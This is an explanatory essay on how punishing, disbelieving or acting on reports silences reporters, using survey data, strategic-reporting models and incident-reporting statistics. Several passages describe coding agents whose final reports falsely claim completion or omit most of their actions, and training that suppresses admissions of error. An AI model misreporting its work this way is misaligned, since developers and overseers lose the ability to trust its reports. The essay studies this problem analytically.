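# How to detect that a credibility policy has degraded a reporting channel

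## What it means for reports to lose information

Institutions depend on reports of facts that only the reporter can easily see. Patients fill in screening forms, soldiers answer questions about their mental health, nurses log their own mistakes, and developers ask AI systems to say what they did and admit what went wrong. A *reporting channel* is the route by which someone who knows a fact tells someone who does not. The *state* is the fact itself, whether or not anyone can check it. The receiver's *credibility policy* is the rule, written or unwritten, for how far to believe a report and what to do to the reporter because of it. Reporters learn this policy, and a bad one can lead reporters in different states to give the same answer. The receiver then learns less from the reports, even though they keep arriving.

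Under European rules, French airline pilots see a medical examiner once a year, and anxiety and depressive disorders are grounds for suspending their medical fitness. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,220 pilots anonymously, and 28.3% said they kept psychological symptoms from the examiner for fear of losing their medical certificate.

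In organisations the reporter is often an employee, such as a nurse deciding whether to formally report a prick from a used needle to the hospital. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nurses at one Chinese infectious-disease hospital did not report 373 of 747 such exposures over a year. It also found that underreporting was more common among nurses who thought poorly of the hospital's safety climate.

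A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own. It ends its work with a report, which developers use to decide what to do next. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), AI judges that grade such work can rely on confident closing language, and a policy of relying on it favours agents that declare success.

### Punishing, disbelieving and acting

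A policy can silence reporters in at least three ways, and they differ in whom they silence.

Punishment is the plainest reason that reports lose information. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, made a fatal medication error and reported it promptly, as the hospital required. The hospital fired her eight days later, prosecutors charged her, and in March 2022 a court found her guilty of two felonies. Soon afterwards, Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses at another hospital. All eight thought the publicity might affect timely reporting, and some had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. Eight interviews can show how the deterrent works on a person, but not how many reports went missing.

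Disbelief can make people report less even when they face no sanction. For *Painful subjects*, Doyle, Vershaw and Halverson (2026) interviewed 39 people with Ehlers-Danlos syndromes, a group of connective-tissue disorders whose pain is hard to confirm from outside. About half described clinicians doubting their pain, and many responded by going quiet; one said, "I shut down and just kind of pass it off". Others understated their pain in advance because they expected doubt. *Epistemic injustice in the therapeutic relationship in psychiatry* explains that the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this *testimonial smothering*, in which speakers limit their testimony to what they think the hearer will take in. Some of the people interviewed also began to doubt that their own pain was real. This loss is worse because a safer way of asking cannot recover what the reporter no longer believes.

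A credibility policy can also discount only one of the possible answers. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) describes how people commonly accept an AI system's denial of inner states at face value but dismiss an affirmation as a product of training. Training shapes both answers, so it cannot justify treating them differently. Under this policy, an affirmation can never change the receiver's mind, whatever its source.

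The third route is to believe the report and respond in a way the reporter does not want. Grounding a pilot who reports anxiety may be sensible and kindly meant, but it still penalises honesty. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) asked two online samples of US adults whether they had ever kept depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault from a clinician. Of those who had experienced at least one of these, 47.5% in one sample and 40.0% in the other had withheld something. Their reasons included not wanting a difficult follow-up, such as taking antidepressants or seeing a therapist (62.4% and 51.1% of cases), and fear of a lecture or of judgement (66.4% and 53.4%), so the same person often has both motives. Reporters may also see a response as punishment when the receiver does not. *Why People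 Conceal Mental Health Problems* analyses TikTok posts in which some patients regarded a stay in hospital as punishment for having been honest.

Formal models of strategic reporting work out when silence pays. For the receiver, what matters is whether it falls evenly. If every pilot skipped the question at random, the examiner would have fewer answers of the same quality. The survey of French pilots suggests otherwise. Among those who withheld symptoms from the examiner, 24.1% scored in the range for a confirmed anxiety disorder, against 6.2% of those who did not. Silence is concentrated among the people the examination exists to find. (The respondents were volunteers from a union mailing list, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the gap between them.)

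### Four quantities

Suppose a person's state is either having a condition or not having it, and their report is either yes or no. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who report yes. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of people without the condition who report yes. Both describe how people report given their state.

The receiver sees only the answer and has to judge from it whether the condition is present. The *predictive value* of an answer is how often that answer is right, and "yes" and "no" each have their own. Both depend on how common the condition is as well as on how people report. When a condition is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false yeses than true ones.

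*Informativeness* puts all of this into one number, the amount by which a report reduces uncertainty about the state. The idea of treating patient and doctor as a communication channel goes back to a 1971 paper by Good and Card, as *Fifty years of Shannon information theory* recounts, and the mathematics is Claude Shannon's. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, sets it out for medical tests. Begin with the uncertainty before any report, the *entropy* of the state S:

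H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over the possible states, and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A condition that affects one person in ten has 0.47 bits, because guessing "no" is already right nine times in ten. Now let the report R arrive, and write H(S|R) for the uncertainty that remains on average. The difference is the *mutual information*:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R)

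The mutual information between the report and the condition is zero when people with and without the condition say yes at the same rate, and it equals H(S), the entropy of the condition, when the report always reveals whether the person has it. *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors* gives formulas for calculating it from sensitivity, false-alarm rate and prevalence, or from the predictive values and the proportions of yes and no answers.

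Real tests often remove less uncertainty than one might guess. Benish reanalyses data on 1,057 patients examined for a blood clot in the deep veins. The initial uncertainty was 0.680 bits, and a standard blood test removed 0.125 bits on average. Merging answers also loses information. For a hypothetical test with a continuous result, Benish finds that the full reading yields 0.106 bits, while a simple positive or negative yields only 0.071. A third of the information is lost even though nobody has given a false answer. Something similar happens when people with mild and severe symptoms all tick the same box.

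### One thousand people, before and after

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a condition. A receiver asks all 1,000 whether they have it, then adopts a new credibility policy and asks again. The same 100 have the condition both times.

| | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition who say yes | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People without it who say yes | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
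| All yes answers | 125 | 29 |
| Yes answers that are right | 64% | 69% |
| No answers that hide a case | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 80 of 971 (8.2%) |
| Informativeness | 0.21 bits | 0.04 bits |

Sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 20% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%. A yes is now slightly more reliable, because false alarms fell by a factor of five and true reports by a factor of four. The predictive value of a yes rises whenever false alarms fall by a larger factor than true reports, however many cases go unreported.

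Before a report arrives, the receiver has 0.469 bits of uncertainty in both periods. Before the policy, a yes leaves the receiver with odds of 64 to 36, or 0.943 bits of uncertainty, and a no leaves 0.157 bits. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives 0.125 × 0.943 + 0.875 × 0.157 = 0.255, so the channel removes 0.469 − 0.255 = 0.214 bits, nearly half of the initial uncertainty. After the policy, a yes leaves 0.894 bits and a no leaves 0.411, for a weighted average of 0.425. The channel then removes only 0.044 bits, less than a tenth of the initial uncertainty.

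The number of hidden cases has quadrupled, from 20 to 80, but a receiver who follows up only the yes answers and files the rest won't see them. By every figure this receiver has, the policy is a success, since the workload has fallen by three quarters and the share of wasted investigations has dropped from 36% to 31%. This kind of error is called *verification bias*, in which the receiver checks only some reports, usually the alarming ones, and judges the whole channel by the results.

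Coding agents show the same lopsidedness. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the researchers compared the builders' final reports with records of what the builders had done. All nine reports that the record contradicted claimed completion. Of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure, the record contradicted none. Someone who audited only the admissions would have found a spotless channel. (No policy changed during that comparison, so it says nothing about why the errors fell on that side.)

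The damage is the loss of information, not the fall in yes answers from 125 to 29. Suppose the new policy had only made people without the condition more careful, so that 80 of the 100 people with it still said yes and none of the other 900 did. Yes answers would have dropped from 125 to 80, but informativeness would have risen to 0.33 bits. If instead 125 people had still said yes, but people with and without the condition had been equally likely to do so, the count would have stayed the same and the channel would have carried no information. A report rate measures how often people say yes, while informativeness measures how much their answers depend on whether they have the condition. Hospital managers have often confused the two, and Nuckols (2011) complains in *Incident Reporting* that the field overemphasises the absolute number of reports.

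### Four signs and two rival explanations

In practice nobody hands the receiver the table above. The true number of cases is usually the very thing in doubt, which leaves indirect signs. There are four main candidates:

- Falling counts: fewer people report the state than before.
- Bunching: answers pile up at the *acceptable answer*, the one that costs the reporter least under the current policy.
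- Decoupling from outcomes: reports stop matching what later events or independent records reveal.
- Shifts after policy changes: answers move when the consequences of answering change, although the state had no reason to.

Each of them can appear in a channel that no policy has harmed, so any test has two other explanations to exclude.

One possible explanation for fewer yes answers is that fewer people are ill. Arithmetic can sometimes rule this out. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a population of 1,000 with no cases would still produce 50 yes answers, so a count of 29 cannot come from better health alone. A count of 65 could, since 20 cases would produce exactly that. Measuring information in bits has the same problem, because mutual information also depends on how common the condition is, as Benish points out. If cases fell from 100 to 20 and everybody reported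 as before, mutual information would drop from 0.21 to 0.05 bits, almost as far as in the worked example. Comparisons over time therefore have to hold prevalence fixed or use sensitivity and the false-alarm rate directly.

Worse, the policy may change both the reporting and the conditions being reported. The nurses whom Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed expected coworkers to report less after the Vaught case, but they also described becoming more cautious, and some would no longer act on a doctor's spoken order. If error reports fell at their hospital, fewer errors might explain part of the drop.

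The other rival explanation is that the channel never carried the information. Nuckols estimated that hospital reporting systems capture under 10% of adverse events and errors, and added that staff often do not recognise an error when one occurs. The inspector general of the US health department reached a similar view in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases, and that capturing it was not standard practice in another 18%. Neither reason need involve fear. Among Tang and colleagues' nurses, those with only a vague idea of the reporting procedure, or none, were 56% more likely to have left an exposure unreported, and a gentler policy would do little to help nurses who do not know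 how to report.

This second rival explanation is much harder to dismiss for AI systems. Part of the reason is that their reports can omit a lot simply by being brief. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 coding sessions and found that agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, whether or not a human later had to correct the work. Reports about inner states raise a deeper doubt. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes models whose self-reports shifted after an intervention that had no bearing on the task. It considers two readings: the reports track no real state, or the intervention altered an internal state and the reports changed with it. These correspond to the two rivals, but here it is difficult even to say which fact the report is about. Researchers can change a model's self-report by steering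 its internal representations, but *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that this ties the report only to its own precursor inside the model and leaves open whether the report depends on the state it describes. Anyone who blames a credibility policy for an uninformative AI self-report first needs evidence that answers to the same question varied with the state under some other policy.

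## What models of strategic reporting predict an observer will see

Economists model a reporter as someone who knows a fact, cares what the receiver does about it, and chooses what to report with both in mind. In some of these models, reports stop when the channel is damaged, while in others they continue or even increase but carry almost no information.

### Coarse answers and safe answers

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. If the two want different things, the sender in effect reveals only which interval the number falls in. The intervals can be finer when their preferences are closer.

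Suppose a patient's pain is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The doctor wants to match the strength of treatment to the pain, while the patient wants treatment 0.1 stronger than that. An exact figure would not be credible, because the patient would gain by inflating it. At most two messages can be credible, "mild" for pain below 0.3 and "severe" for pain above it. The doctor answers "mild" with treatment of 0.15 and "severe" with 0.65. A patient at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, midway between the two treatments, and so has no reason to prefer either message. If the gap in preferences shrinks to 0.01, seven messages become possible, and at 0.25 or more no message carries any information. Patients might still write a seven or a nine on a ten-point scale, but the difference would no longer reflect their pain.

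Coarse answers don't prove that the reporter wants a different decision, because a reporter who only wants to look well informed may also give them. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) considers experts with this motive, whom others judge by comparing their advice with what happened. Even when unlimited messages are available, these experts use at most two, which convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. In *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), experts who want to look accurate can likewise credibly pass on only part of what they know.

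A reporter may also worry about looking biased. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants what the decision maker wants, but whom the decision maker might mistake for a biased adviser. Suppose the true state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser's evidence is right three times in four. Half of all advisers are biased and always say 1 because they want the decision maker to believe it, while the other half report what they see. A report of 0 then proves that the adviser is honest, while a report of 1 lowers the probability that she is honest from 50% to 43% even if she turns out to be right, and to 20% if she turns out to be wrong.

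An honest adviser therefore gains standing by saying 0, whatever she has seen. If she cares mostly about the current decision, she can still tell the truth. But Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough to her, no information gets through. She would say 0 in any case to protect her influence, so the decision maker would learn nothing from hearing it. Wanting people to listen to her next time is enough to cause this, even if she is neither vain nor afraid.

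An observer can check how receivers respond as well as what reporters say. In the model, if receivers trust a reporter less after an unwelcome report that turned out to be correct, honest reporters have a reason to shade their answers. This prediction holds only if receivers suspect bias in one known direction. If they suspect it in both directions and the scale has many points, answers cluster in the middle. The evidence must also be noisy and impossible to verify afterwards, since otherwise a lie would expose the liar. Not all discounting is harmful, because, as Morris points out, concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps receivers identify them.

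### Threats, noise and missing complaints

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) adds someone who can punish the reporter. A principal (say, a head office) wants to stop misconduct by an agent (a branch manager). A monitor (an employee at the branch) sees what the manager does and can complain. Head office commits in advance to investigate with probability σ₁ after a complaint and σ₀ without one. The manager cannot see the complaint, but he can see an investigation, and he can threaten beforehand to punish the employee if one happens.

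Let a be the value to the employee of an investigation after she has complained about real misconduct, b its value if she kept quiet, and r the harm the manager threatens. She complains if

σ₁(a − r) ≥ σ₀(b − r)

The ratio λ = σ₁/σ₀ measures how strongly an investigation points to a complaint. To silence the employee, the manager must threaten more than (λa − b)/(λ − 1), and this amount falls as λ rises. A high ratio also means that the manager rarely has to carry out the threat, because investigations are rare once the employee keeps quiet. If head office investigates only after complaints, he never has to carry it out.

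The remedy is to investigate some branches that nobody has complained about. The employee then has an innocent explanation when investigators turn up, and the manager's threat commits him to punishing people who kept quiet, which costs him something each time. Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate this with a manager who gains 5 from misconduct and loses 10 if head office investigates it. Each unit of harm he inflicts costs him 20, and the employee's values are a = 4 and b = 1. Their formulas then give these results for three policies:

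| Investigation without a complaint | Investigation after a complaint | Ratio λ | What the manager does | Does the employee complain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100 | Misbehaves and silences her | No |
| 2.5% | 20% | 8 | Misbehaves and tolerates the complaint | Yes |
| 7.5% | 60% | 8 | Behaves | No |

When head office pursues every complaint and almost nothing else, the manager loses 0.9 on average by silencing the employee and gains 5 from misbehaving. If head office instead acts 2.5% of the time without a complaint and 20% of the time after one, he would lose about 2.5 by silencing her and 2 by letting her complain, so he lets her complain. Tripling both probabilities raises those losses to 7.4 and 6, which both exceed his gain, so he stops misbehaving.

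Head office receives no complaints in either the top row, where the manager misbehaves, or the bottom row, where he behaves. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove more generally that if head office doesn't know people's motives, a complaint rate observed under a single policy is compatible with any amount of misconduct.

Head office can learn more by comparing complaint rates under two policies, provided that it scales both probabilities by the same factor. With λ unchanged, neither side's reasoning about complaints changes unless the manager changes his conduct. Any change in the complaint rate must therefore come from managers who have stopped misbehaving. Suppose employees complain at 30% of branches, and at 12% after head office triples both probabilities. Head office can then infer, without verifying any complaints, that at least 18% of managers have stopped, so at least 18% were misbehaving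 before and at least 18% are behaving now.

They therefore advise getting people to complain first and scaling up enforcement afterwards. Head office lowers the ratio until complaints arrive, as in the middle row of the table, and then raises both probabilities together until complaints fall. A fall at that stage is good news, though it may not be after other policy changes. In one of their examples, head office investigates more often but also lowers the ratio, and complaints drop from 70% to 30% while misconduct rises from zero to 30%. This can happen because some employees complain maliciously about honest managers, and because investigations hurt honest managers too, which weakens managers' reason to stay honest.

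The bound also requires managers to have had time to adjust. A more direct test for silence works just after a change, when only employees have reacted. Head office raises the rate at which it investigates without a complaint and keeps the rate at which it investigates after a complaint the same. If no employee wants to harm an honest manager, the rise in complaints is a lower bound on the misconduct that was going unreported.

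A head office may not want to be seen ignoring complaints, so Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose adding the noise when complaints are recorded. An experiment in factories has since tested this method. Suppose the system records a complaint 90% of the time when an employee makes one and 10% of the time when she doesn't. A recorded complaint then doesn't prove that she made one. If 26% of records show a complaint, the share of employees who actually complained is (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 20%.

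Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer one real case, which they call only suggestive. Until 2004 the British regulator of company accounts investigated only after complaints, and it received about 4 a year. It then began examining 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. A company's auditor is its most likely informant, so under the old system an investigated company would have known whom to blame. But accounting standards were also changing across Europe in those years.

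### Severe punishment and several accusers

Waiting for several people to make the same accusation can fail as a substitute for such noise, as *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows. In its model, a boss can wrong either of two employees, and each employee knows only whether he or she was wronged. An accuser faces retaliation if the boss escapes conviction. Each employee also has private reasons, such as a grudge or a friendship, to want the boss convicted or acquitted. The judge considers the accusations together and convicts if the boss is likely enough to have committed *at least one* offence.

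When punishment is very severe, the argument runs as follows:

1. One accusation cannot be enough to convict. If it were, two would convict for certain, and the boss would never dare to offend. A judge who understood this would then have no reason to believe an accuser.
2. Conviction therefore takes two accusations, so a boss who offends at all wrongs only one employee.
3. The victim infers that the other employee probably has nothing to report, and that a lone accusation will fail and bring retaliation. An employee who was not wronged thinks it more likely that the other one was, which makes a false accusation safer.
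4. These beliefs push victims towards silence and non-victims towards accusing, until both accuse at nearly the same rate.

As punishment grows without limit, accusations become worthless as evidence, and the probability of an offence approaches the judge's threshold for conviction. If the judge requires 95% certainty, the boss offends almost 95% of the time. (This extreme figure assumes that every boss would offend if it paid.)

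Counting reports would not reveal this failure. Each employee is more likely to accuse when there are two potential accusers than when there is one. With more than two, each is even more likely to accuse, but their combined reports carry less information.

Clustering among accusations is more revealing, but only when it is present. When punishment is severe and the judge pools accusations, two accusations against the same boss should coincide no more often than chance. In a middle range of punishments, one accusation can be enough to convict, and a boss who offends tends to wrong both employees. Victims can then expect support, so their accusations become informative and arrive together. But a good policy can also produce no clusters. Pei and Strulovici find that when the judge considers each alleged offence separately, offences against different employees are unrelated and each accusation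 is strong evidence. A lack of clusters is therefore consistent with both the worst policy and a good one. Clusters are more encouraging, unless accusers are copying one another.

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), an earlier version of the work, adds a few serial offenders, bosses who will wrong everyone regardless. Because they are rare, each victim still assumes that the boss has probably spared the others, and a serial offender may go unpunished.

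Severe punishment does not have this effect when there is only one possible witness. Pei and Strulovici find that an accusation then becomes extremely strong evidence. However, they measure strength as sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, and this ratio can rise while information is lost, as in the earlier example of a thousand people. Sensitivity also falls towards zero in their single-witness case, because conviction becomes so unlikely that even victims seldom risk accusing anyone. Offences become rare, and victims report hardly any of those that still occur.

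Judging each accusation separately is also hard to keep up in practice. Suppose a defendant is accused of two offences and can't have committed both, but there is a 49.5% chance that he committed each one. He is 99% likely to be guilty of one of them, yet he goes free if the threshold for each charge is 50%, while someone who is 51% likely to be guilty of a single charge is punished. Few employers would stick to that rule under public pressure.

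### Reports that colleagues must back

Witnesses can also withhold support because testifying is risky for them. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where a whistleblower reports a problem, colleagues decide whether to back the report, and management accepts or rejects it. A colleague backs the report if the problem looks more serious than a cutoff:

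θ* = [k + φH + Δ·s*/(1 − s*)] / B

Here k is the trouble of speaking up, φH is the harm a witness expects when investigators turn to the witness's own conduct, and s* is the share of colleagues whose support management requires. Δ is how much better off a colleague is for having stayed silent if management rejects the report. B is the credit, per unit of seriousness, for backing a report that management accepts.

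This formula does not include legal protection for the whistleblower. Ercole concludes that stronger protection can produce more reports without producing more that management upholds, and that the number upheld is the better measure of success. However, reporting in the model always brings the whistleblower some personal harm, so one who was certain of rejection would stay silent however good the protection. Reports can therefore rise without more being upheld only if some whistleblowers overestimate their chances or gain something from reporting itself.

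Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who come forward to support a report, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities give to cartel members who confess. The amnesty would remove φH, so the cutoff would fall by φH/B. The effect is largest when a problem involves a whole team, because every witness then has something to fear. If the amnesty works, more reports should arrive with corroboration. But an amnesty alone changes nothing if whistleblowers are still too frightened to report, or if colleagues fabricate complaints against them. Ercole did not estimate any of these quantities from hospital data, so the model shows how the failure could arise but not how often it does.

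In the model, a credibility policy can also get worse over time. Hospital files may record a report as "unsubstantiated" without recording whether anybody investigated it, and a new manager reads this as evidence that staff raise false concerns. Suppose 80% of reports are genuine in a good reporting culture and 40% in a bad one, and new managers assume their predecessors investigated half of all reports. Each such entry then multiplies the odds that the culture is good by 0.6/0.8. Five entries lower a manager's confidence that the culture is good from 50% to 19%, even if nobody investigated any of the five reports. An observer would see the share of upheld reports fall as managers come and go, with no change in the reports themselves.

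### The predicted signs and their assumptions

| Predicted sign | Source | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine distinctions on a scale stop tracking the state | Sobel and Crawford; Ottaviani and Sørensen | The reporter wants a different decision, or wants to look well informed |
| Answers gather at the safe end, and correct but unwelcome reports cost reporters trust | Morris | Receivers suspect bias in one direction; reporters care about their future influence |
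| Complaints rise soon after the receiver starts investigating cases without complaints | Chassang and Padró i Miquel | Someone can retaliate but sees only the investigation; no reporter is malicious |
| Complaints change after the receiver scales up all investigation in proportion | Chassang and Padró i Miquel | People have had time to adjust; nothing else that affects conduct or reporting has changed |
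| Accusations become more common but coincide no more often than chance | Pei and Strulovici | Punishment is severe; the judge pools accusations; failed accusers face retaliation |
| Reports rise and upheld reports do not | Ercole | Management needs corroboration, and corroborating exposes the witness |

Several of these assumptions fail for an AI system, whose answers depend on *post-training*, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant by rewarding or imitating preferred answers. The people in the reporting models know the relevant fact and foresee the consequences of reporting it, but training can change a system's answers without such foresight. If graders mark down admissions of error, training makes admissions rarer, whether or not the system represents the grader. Answers should still gather at the safe end, as in Morris's model, but the timing may differ. A patient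 can answer differently on the day a clinic changes its rules, while a trained system may keep its old habits until developers retrain it, unless it reads about the new rules in its instructions and responds to them. An auditor who changes only the stated consequences and sees no shift in answers has therefore not shown that the channel is sound.

Added noise also loses its purpose in post-training. It protects an employee by making threats less worthwhile for a manager, but in post-training the developer usually both receives the reports and sets the rewards, so there is no third party to deter. If admissions still earn less reward on average, random grading errors weaken the incentive against admitting but don't reverse it.

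Agreement between reporters is also weaker evidence when they are copies of one AI model. Pei and Strulovici give each witness separate private motives, whereas the copies share the same training and can all repeat the same error. A silenced employee still knows what the manager did, but training may change what a system represents internally as well as what it reports. Such a system, like the patients who came to doubt their own pain, might no longer hold the information that a safer question is meant to recover.

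Comparing policies is still useful, but the policies to compare are the ones used in training. Developers would train two versions of a system under different rewards and ask both the same questions, choosing questions whose answers the developers already know.

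## What report counts can and cannot show

The number of reports is usually the cheapest sign to watch, and many organisations already have it. If N people each answer yes or no, the expected number of yes answers is

Y = N × [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of people who have the condition, s is sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. The receiver knows Y and N, but p, s and f are all unknown. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a count of 65 in 1,000 fits 20 cases if most of them speak up, but it fits 100 cases just as well if four in five keep quiet. Incident logs are harder still to interpret, because nobody knows how many incidents staff could have reported.

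### Better-led wards, more recorded errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected well-run hospital units to have fewer drug errors. She picked eight units at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 of 289 staff answered a survey about how their unit worked.

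The units that staff rated more highly had higher error rates. The error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached staff and 0.76 with how well staff thought the unit performed (0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they match exactly). Sicker patients did not explain this, since adjusting for severity of illness made the pattern slightly stronger. Edmondson concluded that the rate reflected willingness to report errors as well as the number of errors made.

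Edmondson's best evidence comes from separating errors by how the investigators learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that chart review also found. Good coaching was therefore associated mainly with errors that someone had chosen to disclose. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking largely matched the error rates. But eight units are too few to be sure that 0.79 and 0.31 really differ, and Edmondson acknowledges that her data cannot separate actual errors from detected ones.

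Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The impact of safety organizing, trusted leadership, and care pathways*, judged safety practices on nursing units by the same figure, reported medication errors. If Edmondson is right, a unit could do well on that measure because its nurses are afraid to report.

### Comparing whole hospitals

England has collected incident reports nationally since 2003, and regulators have used reporting rates to judge how safe hospitals are. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) tested this use by comparing reports from 2011 with other information on each trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals. Reporting rates had almost no correlation with mortality (−0.01) or with patients' ratings of their care (0.09). Their correlation with legal claims per bed was only −0.15, which chance could explain,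 although the paper's abstract links more reports to fewer claims.

The staff survey was a little more informative. Reporting rates were higher where staff said that their trust encouraged reporting (correlation 0.26) and kept them informed about incidents (0.23), and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Rates had no reliable relation to whether staff had recently seen an incident (0.09), although that is closer to a measure of how much was going wrong. All of these correlations are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in reporting rates between trusts.

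Kaya, Ustebay and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of safety culture on incident reporting*, also found it hard to predict reporting from staff attitudes. They used answers to 41 survey questions from 109 acute trusts over five years, sorted the trusts into thirds by number of reports, and tried 14 machine-learning methods. The best method placed trusts in the right third 58.5% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Even this may overstate how well survey answers predict reporting, because the method predicted total reports, which should be higher at bigger trusts, and a random split of the data could let it train on one year from a trust and be tested on another year from the same trust.

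Harassment, work pressure and a compassionate culture mattered most, but Kaya and colleagues describe some of the effects as conflicting. For example, harassment by colleagues made the model more likely to place a hospital in the top third for number of reports and less likely to place it in the other two. These results may not conflict, since a higher chance of being in one third always means a lower chance of being elsewhere. The pattern may simply mean that hospitals with more harassment filed more reports. That doesn't fit the simple view that hostility silences staff, though Kaya and colleagues suggest that staff may have reported some of the abuse itself as incidents. On the same reading, hospitals also filed more reports where staff could meet the demands on their time and felt that their work made a difference to patients.

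Reporting systems also capture so few events that a small change in willingness to report can hide a real change in safety. Howell and colleagues cite a review of case notes that found the English system had captured 5% of the errors that harmed patients. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review that put the figure for voluntary reporting at about 4% when measured against a search of patient records for warning signs. In a comparison of 795 patient records cited in *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery*, voluntary reports identified 1% of the adverse events that three methods combined found.

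Suppose 1,000 errors harm patients at a hospital and staff report 5% of them, or 50. If these errors then fall by 10% and staff begin to report 6%, the number of reports rises to 54 even though the hospital has become safer.

In 2012 HHS OIG estimated that US hospitals' incident reporting systems captured 14% of harm events among Medicare patients. Staff had not seen another 61% as reportable, and the remaining 25% were events that they commonly reported but had not reported this time. A punitive policy could explain the 25% more easily than the 61%. (The more recent finding that hospitals missed half of harm events isn't comparable, because it also gave them credit for events that other surveillance systems caught.)

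A total count also doesn't show who is reporting. Nuckols notes that doctors file only 1% to 3% of incident reports, although 94% of the adverse events in one major study involved doctors' care. A hospital's total could therefore stay level even if its doctors stopped reporting.

England finished replacing its national incident reporting system in 2024, but the counts are no easier to interpret. The *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (NHS England, 2026) lists 804,069 incidents for January to March 2026, with acute trusts recording from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. NHS England warns that a low rate may reflect under-recording and that a high rate may reflect a more open culture. It thinks the yearly rise in reports is likely due to a better recording culture.

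The NHS staff survey offers little support for that explanation. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, staff confidence in speaking up and in their organisation's willingness to act has barely changed in five years and fell slightly in 2025. Easier recording may explain more of the rise. The denominator can also be wrong. NHS England corrected its figures for the previous quarter after leaving out two months of ambulance contacts, which had made reporting rates at ambulance trusts look too high.

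### Events that are hard to hide

One way to tell whether a drop in reports reflects fewer accidents or less reporting is to compare events that people can hide with events that they can't. If a factory becomes safer, sprains and deaths should both become rarer. If its workers become afraid to report, recorded sprains will fall but recorded deaths will not.

Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, used this idea to explain why reported workplace accidents fall when unemployment rises. Work might really be safer in a recession, since firms hire fewer inexperienced people and push their staff less hard. But workers may also believe that reporting an accident puts them first in line for dismissal, which is a bigger threat when jobs are scarce. In the model, an injured worker reports if

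γ(α) > V_E − V_A

Here γ(α) is the compensation for an injury of severity α, V_E is the value of the job to someone who has never reported an accident, and V_A is its value to someone who has. Compensation rises with severity, so workers report every injury above some cutoff. Higher unemployment raises the cutoff, so more of the milder injuries go unreported.

Boone and van Ours tested this on 314 observations from 16 countries, controlling for fixed differences between countries, yearly changes common to all of them, and each country's own trend. When unemployment rose by 1%, non-fatal accidents per worker fell by 0.32%. Fatal accidents fell by 0.03%, which was not statistically significant. At those rates, a doubling of unemployment would reduce reported non-fatal accidents by about 20% and fatal ones by about 2%.

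Other results also favour the reporting explanation. If accident rates changed because safety changed, longer working hours and employment growth should raise them, but neither had a detectable effect. Unemployment made less difference in countries with generous unemployment benefits, where people lose less income when they lose a job. *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) used Austrian data on individual workers and firms, and found that workers who reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later. Workers also reported fewer moderate accidents when dismissals at their firm seemed likely.

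An observer can turn this into a *severity ratio*, the number of reported minor events divided by the number of reported severe ones. If nobody can hide a severe event and the true mix of minor and severe events stays the same, the ratio changes by the same factor as the share of minor events that people report. Based on the figures from Boone and van Ours, doubling unemployment would lower that share by about 18%.

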